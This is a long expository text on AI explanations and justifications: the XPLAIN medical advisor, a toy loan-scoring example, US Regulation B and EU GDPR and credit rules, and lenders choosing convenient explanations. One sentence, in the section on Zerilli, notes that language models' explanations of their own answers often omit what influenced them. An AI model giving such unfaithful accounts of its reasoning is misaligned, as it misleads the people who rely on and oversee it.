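Digitalis, a drug that originally came from the foxglove, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one is small, and some patients are more sensitive than others. At MIT, Pauker, Silverman and Gorry wrote a program called the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which asked a doctor about the patient and recommended a dose. In 1979, William Swartout had medical students and fellows try it and ask whatever came to mind. Some wanted to know how the program calculated a number. Others wanted its reasons, such as why it was reducing a dose temporarily. (Swartout told them that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.)

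The program could describe its calculations by translating its own code into English. Its description of the calcium check was roughly that, if the patient's blood calcium is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets the reduction factor to 0.75 and adds high calcium to the reasons for a reduction. If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, the answer listed the goal (beginning therapy), a step toward it (checking sensitivities), and the current check (calcium).

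Swartout (1981) points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that this method guarantees that the explanation agrees with the code, which makes it about as faithful as an explanation can be. But a doctor can't learn from it why high calcium is a reason to give less digitalis. The programmers used that knowledge to write the program but left it out of the code because the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe, which works even if the cook doesn't know what the baking powder is for.

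Swartout's solution, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was a system of the same name that wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of its reasoning. The system drew on two collections of medical knowledge. The "domain model" contained facts about causes, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The "domain principles" contained general methods, such as lowering the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangers.

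XPLAIN combined the two as follows:

1. Start with the goal of administering digitalis and break it into smaller goals, such as anticipating a toxic reaction.
2. Find a principle that serves the smaller goal, and search the domain model for conditions that fit it. High calcium and low potassium both fit.
3. Write an instruction for each condition, such as reducing the dose if potassium is low.
4. Keep the goal, the principle and the matching facts on record with the instruction.

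The new program could use this record to explain why it needed the potassium level when a doctor asked. The explanation was that the program was anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both make the heart's pacing less secure, which could lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

That answer supports reducing the dose, but not by any particular amount. In one of Swartout's examples, the program multiplies the dose by 0.8 because of high calcium, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.20. XPLAIN prompted its developer for numerical constants when it needed them, so its record presumably contained no medical reason for cutting the dose by a fifth instead of a third.

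Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a cause of increased sensitivity to digitalis, and reduced the dose accordingly. But when Swartout tried to add myxedema to the domain model, its effect didn't combine with the other sensitivities as his principle required. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It therefore belonged in the part of the program that models how patients excrete the drug. No faithfulness metric could have caught this error, because the old explanation matched the old program.

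XPLAIN's method is hard to apply to a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, and no programmer chooses each one, so there is no comparable reasoning to record. Swartout considered working backwards from a finished program to the principles behind it, but he expected this to be ambiguous and to require much the same medical knowledge as writing the program. Someone who tried this with a neural network might find excellent medical reasons for an output that the network had produced in some other way.

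### What counts as a justification

Swartout defines a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". Later definitions separate justification from explanation more sharply. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) uses a definition from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), in which a justification gives reasons why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was reached. Miller also uses their definition of interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An explanation is one way to provide that understanding.

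*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses "justification" differently, for any explanation that concerns a specific decision or group of decisions. It calls other explanations "teaching". By this definition, A's Shapley values are a justification, even though they don't show whether the lender should have denied the loan. A buyer who reads that a toolkit "justifies" a model's decisions should find out which sense the seller means.

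The word "why" causes similar confusion. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round only because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. Even an answer to "what for?" may not justify an action, since people can act for bad purposes. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, therefore distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the action right. If a lender flagged a postcode to keep out an ethnic group, that motivating reason would explain the flag but not justify it.

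In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which covers how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification, which covers the grounds for accepting it. A chemist might see the structure of a molecule in a dream, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments. Górski assigns a model's internal logic to the context of discovery, and reasoning from legal, procedural and social norms to the context of justification. He describes an explanation in which being 55 contributed 40% towards an applicant's rejection. The applicant learns something about the process from it, but not whether a lender may count age against anyone.

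The comparison with science has a limit. Getting the idea from a dream doesn't make a proposed molecular structure wrong, but a prejudiced process might make a loan decision wrongful even if someone later finds a respectable reason for it.

### The argument

These distinctions lead to a short argument about what explanation metrics can show:

1. An explanation of an output states what produced it.
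2. A justification of an output states the norms and evidence that support it.
3. What produced an output may be a bad reason for it, so a true explanation doesn't entail a justification.
4. Faithfulness metrics test only whether an explanation is true to the model.
5. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that the output is justified.

The argument depends most on its third premise, and a real case supports it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and was rejected because of an algorithm that used personality tests. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider the explanation that he would have got an interview if he hadn't scored badly on the test. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the rejection was wrong. Behm also had to establish that his illness caused the low score and that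 the illness was irrelevant to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it hadn't affected his work. Another applicant without such reports might receive the same explanation. It would be equally true for both of them, but only Behm could use it to show that the employer had no good reason to reject him.

An explanation can still be part of a justification. "The score rose because of missed payments" supports a denial if people with missed payments default more often and lenders are allowed to take this into account. No test of the model's behaviour can establish both of these conditions, because one is about borrowers and the other is about what lenders are allowed to do.

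The fourth premise follows from how the metrics work. The infidelity formula, for example, has no term for whether the lender is entitled to use a feature. Plausibility metrics come a little closer to measuring justification because annotators mark what they think justifies a label, but the annotators may be wrong.

Other writers make the same distinction. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite Ed Felten's observation that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it fits a legal or moral code. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations by function. LIME and SHAP can help with factual explanations, which give the inputs and procedures that influenced an outcome. People may also need to know why the standards are just, how to correct or appeal the outcome, and who approved it,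 and one kind of explanation doesn't automatically provide the others.

People often confuse explaining a process with justifying a decision. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, describe how organisations use explainability to defend both a model's individual decisions and the use of AI at all, on the grounds that an explainable system must be trustworthy. Bigdeli et al. reject both inferences, partly because explanations can mislead and partly because even a good one doesn't make the use of AI justifiable.

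### Two applicants with the same score

In the loan model, a decision can be explained without being justified, and vice versa. Applicant B has a flagged postcode and a low income but no missed payments. B's score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9, the same as A's, and the lender denies both loans.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Yes | No |
| Flagged postcode | Yes | Yes |
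| Low income | Yes | Yes |
| Denial score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score without the postcode flag | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Decision without the postcode flag | Deny | Approve |

B's denial is easy to explain. Only the postcode can supply the 0.6, so the "or" in the formula creates no ambiguity. The Shapley method and the removal method both give 0.6 to the postcode, 0.2 to low income and 0 to missed payments. These numbers correctly predict the effect of removing any combination of B's features, so infidelity is 0 whichever removals the test uses. AI Explainability 360's faithfulness metric gives the explanation +1, its highest score.

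This perfect explanation shows that the lender turned B down because of where B lives, but it does not settle whether that is a bad reason. The lender might say that people in the flagged postcode default more often. B might answer that the postcode's default rate does not describe B's own payment record, and that in highly segregated areas a postcode can stand in for race, a risk that Huang and Grote also mention. If the lender's own policy forbids refusing anyone because of their address, the denial breaks that policy, and the faithful explanation is B's best evidence of the breach.

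A's case is the reverse. Suppose the policy allows the lender to refuse a loan for missed payments alone. The loan officer can then cite them as an acceptable reason, but as an explanation they leave out the postcode. If A clears the missed payments and reapplies, A's application will be identical to B's, and the lender will refuse it because of the postcode, a reason its own policy forbids.

Huang and Grote propose a test that separates the two cases. A person has grounds to contest a decision if changing only an inadmissible feature would have reversed it. The feature doesn't have to be the main reason for the decision, and the change doesn't have to be the smallest one that would reverse it. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The employer might prefer to tell him about the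 experience, but he can still contest the decision on the grounds that he would have been hired if he were white.

By this test, B can contest the denial but A can't, because A's score stays at 0.9 without the flag. This is reasonable for A's current application. But the test only detects decisions that the postcode changed, so an auditor who looked only at A's case would miss a rule that affects everyone in that postcode.

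Testing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination that depends on a combination of features. Huang and Grote imagine a candidate who would still have been rejected as a white person or as a man, but not as a white man. Finding such cases requires testing combinations, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features that might be inadmissible.

### Justifying a decision and justifying a model

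B wants to know whether the lender was right to turn down one application. A regulator might ask whether the lender should be using this model at all. Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for the use of a model on everyone it might affect, and treat challenges to single decisions under contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision with relevant grounds. They also separate epistemic justification, which depends on whether the model's outputs are reliable, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. The epistemic and moral sides both arise for a single decision too:

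| | Epistemic | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| **Using the model** | Does it predict defaults accurately for the people who apply? | May a lender score people by postcode? |
| **Denying B's loan** | Is B likely to default? | Is it fair to refuse B because of an address? |

Answering the question in one row doesn't answer the question in the other. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well for different groups and still discriminate against one person. It can also harm a group without harming every member.

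The burden of proof also differs. Developers and lenders have to show that a model is reliable, which takes statistical expertise that applicants can't be expected to have. The public is entitled to assurance that experts have done this properly. But an applicant who contests a decision has to find the fault, and the lender may prefer to hide it.

Epistemic justification is close to a requirement for moral justification, because a model that makes unreliable decisions will almost inevitably be unfair or lack legitimacy. But epistemic justification isn't enough by itself. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something they can measure. Huang and Grote mention health costs as a substitute for health needs. A model could predict costs very accurately and still send care to the wrong people, if some patients cost less because they receive less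 treatment than they need.

Babic and colleagues give two examples in which an explanation does not resolve the main moral issue. One model predicts when a patient will die. Explaining the prediction doesn't settle whether doctors should give patients this information, or make it any less disruptive to their lives. Another model allocates donated organs, and an important issue is whether the resulting distribution is fair. Babic and colleagues conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for using either model ethically.

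### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

People assess decisions by loan officers, judges and councils without knowing what happened in anyone's brain. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that people should assess the decisions of neural networks in these roles the same way, at least as a starting point. If a council bans tall buildings, a statement that its members wanted to preserve local amenities is far more useful than scans of their brains during the vote. Zerilli argues that an account of a network's "beliefs" and "goals" likewise often gives people what they need to assess its decisions. His argument doesn't require networks to literally have beliefs, only that describing them this way is a good way to predict what they do, just as describing a chess program as wanting to win is a good way to predict its moves.

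Such an account must be brief enough for people to use and must predict the system's behaviour significantly better than chance, including on new inputs. It may be highly simplified as long as it predicts this well. Zerilli discusses the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. "There is snow, so it's a wolf" doesn't describe the network's internal calculations, but anyone who knows about wolves can see that it is a bad reason.

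B's denial fits this view well. "The model treats people from flagged postcodes as bad risks" is short, predicts what the lender will do, and gives B something to object to. The officer's account of A's denial is equally short but wrongly implies that A would get the loan after clearing the missed payments. Zerilli's standard therefore does not require a complete account of the network, but it still rules out an explanation that merely sounds right.

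His view is also consistent with the distinction between explanation and justification. He says that these accounts "merely purport to justify" a decision, and that the reader must already know about prudent lending, fair sentencing or whatever else the decision involves. So the right explanation can be enough to assess whether a decision is justified, without showing that it is. But if a network relies on a strange correlation that nobody can account for, a reviewer may know the reason for a decision and still be unable to tell whether it is a good one.

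Zerilli also assumes that the networks he discusses are too simple to deceive anyone about their reasons. That assumption was fair for a classifier but is much less safe for language models, whose explanations of their own answers often omit what influenced them.

### Relying on a track record

A different objection is that a decision can be justified without any explanation. According to reliabilism, a view in epistemology, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. On this view, a good record of predicting defaults would justify the lender's next prediction.

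Huang and Grote explain the reasoning behind this view for machine learning. Developers measure a model's errors on data they kept out of training. If there is enough of this data, and future cases resemble it, the error rate is a good estimate of how often the model will be wrong in use. Developers can get this estimate without looking inside the model, so the model's opacity is "epistemically irrelevant".

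Babic and colleagues point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. That trust comes from clinical trials and from the institutions that run and review them. For an AI model, they require both reliability and an acceptable ethical justification for how the model distributes benefits and harms. They conclude that people can trust a model that meets both requirements, even if nobody can explain it.

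This is a strong case for doing without explanations when the only concern is accuracy. It is weaker for a single decision, because a track record describes a group of past cases and someone has to choose the group. Suppose the lender runs a trial and gives loans to 100 people whom its model would have denied. Ninety of them default, which seems to support denying B:

| People the model would have denied | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
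|---|---|---|---|
| With missed payments | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| Without missed payments, like B | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **90%** |

B belongs to the whole group, where the default rate is 90%, but also to the smaller group, where the rate is 40%. A faithful explanation helps because it shows that B's denial depended on the postcode, and so suggests which past cases to look at. Without a trial like this, the lender would have no record for either group, since it can't observe whether people would have repaid loans they never received.

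A reliable prediction can also support the wrong action. Zerilli describes a system that finds that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. They probably do so because doctors treat them more aggressively. The prediction may be accurate while doctors continue to do this, but a hospital that used it to justify giving asthma patients less care would remove the cause of their recovery. Past outcomes justify a belief about what happens under current treatment, but the hospital needs to know what would happen if the treatment changed.

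A system with a good average record can still contain an unfair rule. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding a system isn't sufficient for trusting it. But the example also counts against relying on results alone. Few patients drive red sports cars, so the rule would barely affect the overall statistics, and people would most likely discover it by learning how the algorithm works.

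### Good reasons and actual reasons

Some philosophers think that a justification must give the reasons a decision was actually based on. Huang and Grote attribute to Dishaw the view that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Zerilli likewise says that the factors someone cites must have actually influenced the decision. If they are right, the officer can't justify A's denial just by finding an acceptable reason for it in A's file.

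Babic and colleagues argue the opposite with a comparison to appeal courts. An American appeal judge typically accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. The judge asks whether the stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives. Several legal arguments can support the same decision, so it may stand even if the trial judge privately had a different argument in mind.

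The comparison works only while people assume that the trial judge acted in good faith. If it came out that the judge had taken a bribe, few people would accept the ruling just because the written opinion was sound. Freiesleben and König note that people can give good reasons for their actions without giving, or even knowing, the actual ones, but they don't accept this as an excuse for AI explanations to do the same.

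Judging the decision separately from the decision-maker resolves part of the disagreement. A reviewer can rely on the missed payments to decide whether A should have a loan, regardless of how the model used them. But the reviewer needs the actual reasons to judge the lender's conduct, because a lender could use postcodes in thousands of decisions and still find an acceptable reason to cite in most of them. On the stricter view, a faithful explanation is necessary for a justification but not sufficient, since B's denial has a perfectly faithful explanation but isn't justified under the lender's policy.

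The lender could make its actual reasons match its good ones by removing the postcode from the formula. A would still score 0.9, now entirely because of missed payments and low income, and B would score 0.3 and get the loan. If A then cleared the missed payments, A's score would also fall to 0.3, as the officer's explanation had implied.

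## What the law asks of an explanation

The law usually requires a lender that turns down an applicant to explain the decision. American and European rules both require the explanation to be truthful, but it is less clear whether the lender must also show that the decision was right.

### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either states the "principal reasons" for the refusal or tells applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule's text as quoted in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*.

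The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* includes these points:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender can cite only factors in that system and can't leave out any that was a principal reason.
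- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

These rules require a faithful explanation but not a justification. In one of the commentary's examples, if the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the denial, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. B's notice would have to name the postcode, but the lender wouldn't have to defend using it. The loan officer's answer to A, missed payments and low income, would probably break the rules because it leaves out a factor that can contribute as much to the score as missed payments.

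Another American law requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used. Under the CFPB commentary, even an accurate list of these factors doesn't replace the principal reasons for the lender's decision, because it explains only the score.

The standards for judging a reason are in a separate part of Regulation B, which changed in 2026. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 22 April removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. B would therefore receive the same notice as before but could do less with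 it, because evidence that the postcode flag mostly excludes one ethnic group no longer establishes a breach of Regulation B by itself. Other laws may still apply.

The bureau's guidance on complex models has changed too. A 2022 circular confirmed that lenders owe accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. A second circular, CFPB (2023), said that lenders could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist when those weren't the real reasons. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but adds that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents.

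The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the commentary, which already require accurate reasons whatever kind of model the lender uses. In July 2026 the trade publication National Mortgage Professional reported, in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), that the bureau had issued guidance on AI underwriting. The bureau's reported position, which would follow from the regulation anyway, is that proprietary and machine-learning models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties.

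### Choosing the reasons with Shapley values

Lenders with complex models need some way to find the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
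3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The score here is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.
4. Put the factors with the largest values in the notice, up to a fixed number.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that for notices of a fixed length, this procedure picks the same reasons as a version of faithfulness correlation:

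Faithfulness of a notice = correlation between the drop in log-odds when a group of factors takes the reference's values and the share of the notice's reasons in that group

The correlation covers every group of factors except the empty group and the full set, and weights each group by the Shapley formula. The procedure therefore depends on a particular view of what makes a notice faithful. Shanklin and colleagues test whether two parts of that view, the reference profile and the treatment of interacting factors, fit the law and its purposes.

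A reference close to the approval threshold has good support. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and to help people see where they fell short. One of the two selection methods in the commentary also compares the applicant with people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

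In the loan model, the highest denial score that still gets a loan is 0.3, for an applicant whose only problem is a low income. The table gives A's Shapley values relative to two approved reference applicants, using the denial score instead of log-odds.

| Reference | Missed payments | Postcode | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features (score 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Low income only (score 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

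Although the lender approves people whose only problem is a low income, a notice with three reasons would include low income with the first reference but not with the second.

The law gives much less guidance on interactions. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Delinquency (overdue debts) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

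| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, because the Shapley method splits the joint effect of 4 between the other two factors. Correcting either of the omitted factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of the named ones. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

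The removal method ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. It would solve this problem, but with the second reference for A, it would give all three features 0, leaving no reasons to put in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this approach fails on an "or", and they leave open how to treat interactions.

The commentary doesn't settle the question because its methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which assumes that each factor has its own score. This is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up points. For a scorecard, the Shapley values measured from those averages equal the gaps that the commentary describes, so the bank's procedure and the official method agree. They can give different results once the model combines factors with an "and" or an "or", as complex models are likely to do many times.

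### Meaningful information in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions in general, not just those about credit. If a decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. They can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, which helps with interpretation but isn't binding.

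In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling left open how much the agency has to explain. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both accepted general weights covering all cases, without an account of the individual one. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had argued in the SCHUFA case that people should get both the general weights and an account of their own case. General weights would be of little use to A, because they might show that missed payments matter a great deal to the lender, but not that the postcode alone would keep A's score at 0.9.

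The Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

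Trade secrets don't automatically override this right. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must describe the process faithfully. The officer's answer to A would not meet this requirement because it leaves out a feature that the lender used. The Court also wanted people to be able to contest decisions, but it didn't require the company to argue that its decision was right.

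Two newer laws add to the GDPR. One is the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply through national law from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18 covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

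The same article limits lenders to relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances". B can check the explanation against this standard. B's income is clearly a financial circumstance, but it is doubtful whether other people's defaults in the same postcode are.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, but the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides that right. It could still matter for loans outside the directive, such as mortgages, when a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely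 automated decisions don't apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the consolidated text for the current date.

### Whether the right includes a justification

Górski argues that these rights should cover legal justification as well as technical explanation. His argument has three steps:

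1. Explanation methods come from the needs of developers, who use them to find faults and improve models.
2. Consumers need something different, namely information they can use to understand a decision and protect their interests.
3. Attributions, formulas or a statement that the lender used AI don't give them this, so a right limited to such material would be empty.

A lender should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Górski compares a credit score to expert evidence. A Polish court that relies on an expert can't justify its judgment just by noting that the expert gave an opinion, and he thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a score.

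He also relies on the wording of the directive, which covers the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board support his reading, since they recommend that companies explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent. Berlin's data protection authority has gone further and required a justification for automated decisions.

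The same texts can be read more narrowly. Some scholars think the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed, because its binding articles never use the word "explanation". The guidelines also support a narrower reading, since they call for simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, not necessarily a full account of the algorithm. And "effects on the decision" may only mean how the processing affected the outcome, which a lender could describe without defending the decision.

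Górski's second step is convincing, but it doesn't show that the lender must supply the legal argument. Once B learns that the postcode decided the denial, B could contest it by citing the directive's limits on relevant information. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* fits a division of work in which the company discloses what it did and the applicant, an authority or a court judges it. Górski's reading would help applicants who don't know about those limits, which is probably most of them.

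Górski's broad reading would also carry a risk if lenders treated a justification as a substitute for an explanation. He describes justification as external and persuasive, and suggests that language models could draft it from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules as a safeguard. A lender could use such a system to write a persuasive argument for denying A because of missed payments, without mentioning the postcode. The broad reading avoids this risk only if the lender must give both an explanation and a justification, as Górski intends.

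*Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. It describes the main aim of an explanation as "justifying a particular result to the individual". Organisations should both show that they designed and used the system responsibly and explain the reasoning behind the particular outcome, including how a statistical result applies to that person's circumstances. The guidance is not a statutory code, so it describes what regulators consider good practice, not what an applicant can demand.

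In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) doubt that explanations from an AI system can do what reasons do in law. They identify four purposes of giving reasons: better and fairer decisions, due process, respect for the people involved, and greater authority for the decision-maker. The first depends on human psychology, because having to write down reasons tends to make a judge think more carefully but has no such effect on a model. They conclude that explanations for end users serve only the fourth purpose well, which is worrying if the explanation makes a bad decision look authoritative.

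Their argument is strongest for a single automated decision. But people still choose the model and its features, and the duty to give reasons can influence them. According to Shanklin and colleagues, American legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves in notices. A lender that knows it must write "postcode" on thousands of notices may remove the postcode flag, unless it can easily write something else.

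### When the lender and the applicant have opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) mainly examines whether a lender can give a different explanation for the same decision. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank explaining a denial to someone who may sue is in an adversarial setting and has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

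The bank doesn't need to lie. Since sound methods can explain the same decision differently, it can choose among them, and Bordt and colleagues identify four things it controls:

- **The explanation method.** SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method can each put a different feature first.
- **The method's settings.** For example, LIME's results depend on how it weights altered inputs and how many it generates.
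- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person about whom they agreed.
- **The reference data.** In a constructed example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

Counterfactual explanations leave just as much choice. Using a common type of model on the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

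An outside examiner could check the lender's explanations, but Bordt and colleagues argue that this would make the explanations redundant. To check whether an explanation matches the model, she must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice, and she could then test directly whether it treats people unfairly. There is no single correct explanation for her to find, even with access to the source code and training data. They conclude that anyone unwilling to let lenders choose among explanations has to forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

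This is a strong argument against letting the lender choose freely, but the law can limit the choice. The lender could hide the postcode from B by choosing a better-paid neighbour as the reference, because the postcode they share would then get a Shapley value of 0. Requiring the reference to be someone the lender would approve prevents this, because the lender approves nobody from that postcode. With any approved reference, B's postcode gets 0.6. American law currently accepts such a reference but doesn't require it. No rule about references would stop a lender from choosing its model partly for the explanations it would produce.

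### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

Huang and Grote reply instead that contesting a decision requires much less than a full account of it. They distinguish the information needed to overturn a decision from the information needed to trigger a review, and think contestability needs only the second. The applicant has to show a serious possibility of error, which doesn't require knowing the model's internal logic or the one true reason for the decision. The claim that B would have got the loan without the postcode flag is either true or false of the model, however many other explanations exist.

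Sometimes an applicant doesn't need an explanation of the model. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank denies Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing Aisha the data on file and asking her to check it would be simpler and more reliable.

Their reply doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a lender can choose which true counterfactuals to disclose. If a high enough income would also have secured the loan under its model, the lender can tell B to earn more and never mention the postcode. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting each applicant choose a limited number of queries to the model, so that B could ask what would happen without the flag. This is close to the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend, except that applicants would do it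 in addition to examiners.

The limit on queries is necessary because people could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. The limit also means applicants must know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers with legal and statistical knowledge. B needs only one query, but A could ask about removing the missed payments, then about removing the postcode flag, and learn both times that the lender would still deny the loan. A case worker who had seen B's denial might suggest a third query that removes both.

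## Whether explanations and their scores show when to trust a model

Suppose the lender uses the model only for advice, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The officer sees a denial score of 0.9 beside an explanation that a toolkit has scored high for faithfulness. The officer could mistake the high faithfulness score for a reason to follow the advice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

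Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how dependable the system actually is, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes reliance as appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

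Trust in a model and reliance on it can differ. An officer might distrust the model but follow it anyway because fifty applications are waiting. Researchers therefore usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do.

Counting correct final decisions isn't enough to measure appropriate reliance, because the officer may have agreed with the model before seeing its advice. Many recent studies ask for a decision before and after the advice, and calculate two numbers:

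Relative AI reliance = switches to the model's correct answer / cases where the person started out wrong and the model was right

Relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept / cases where the person started out right and the model was wrong

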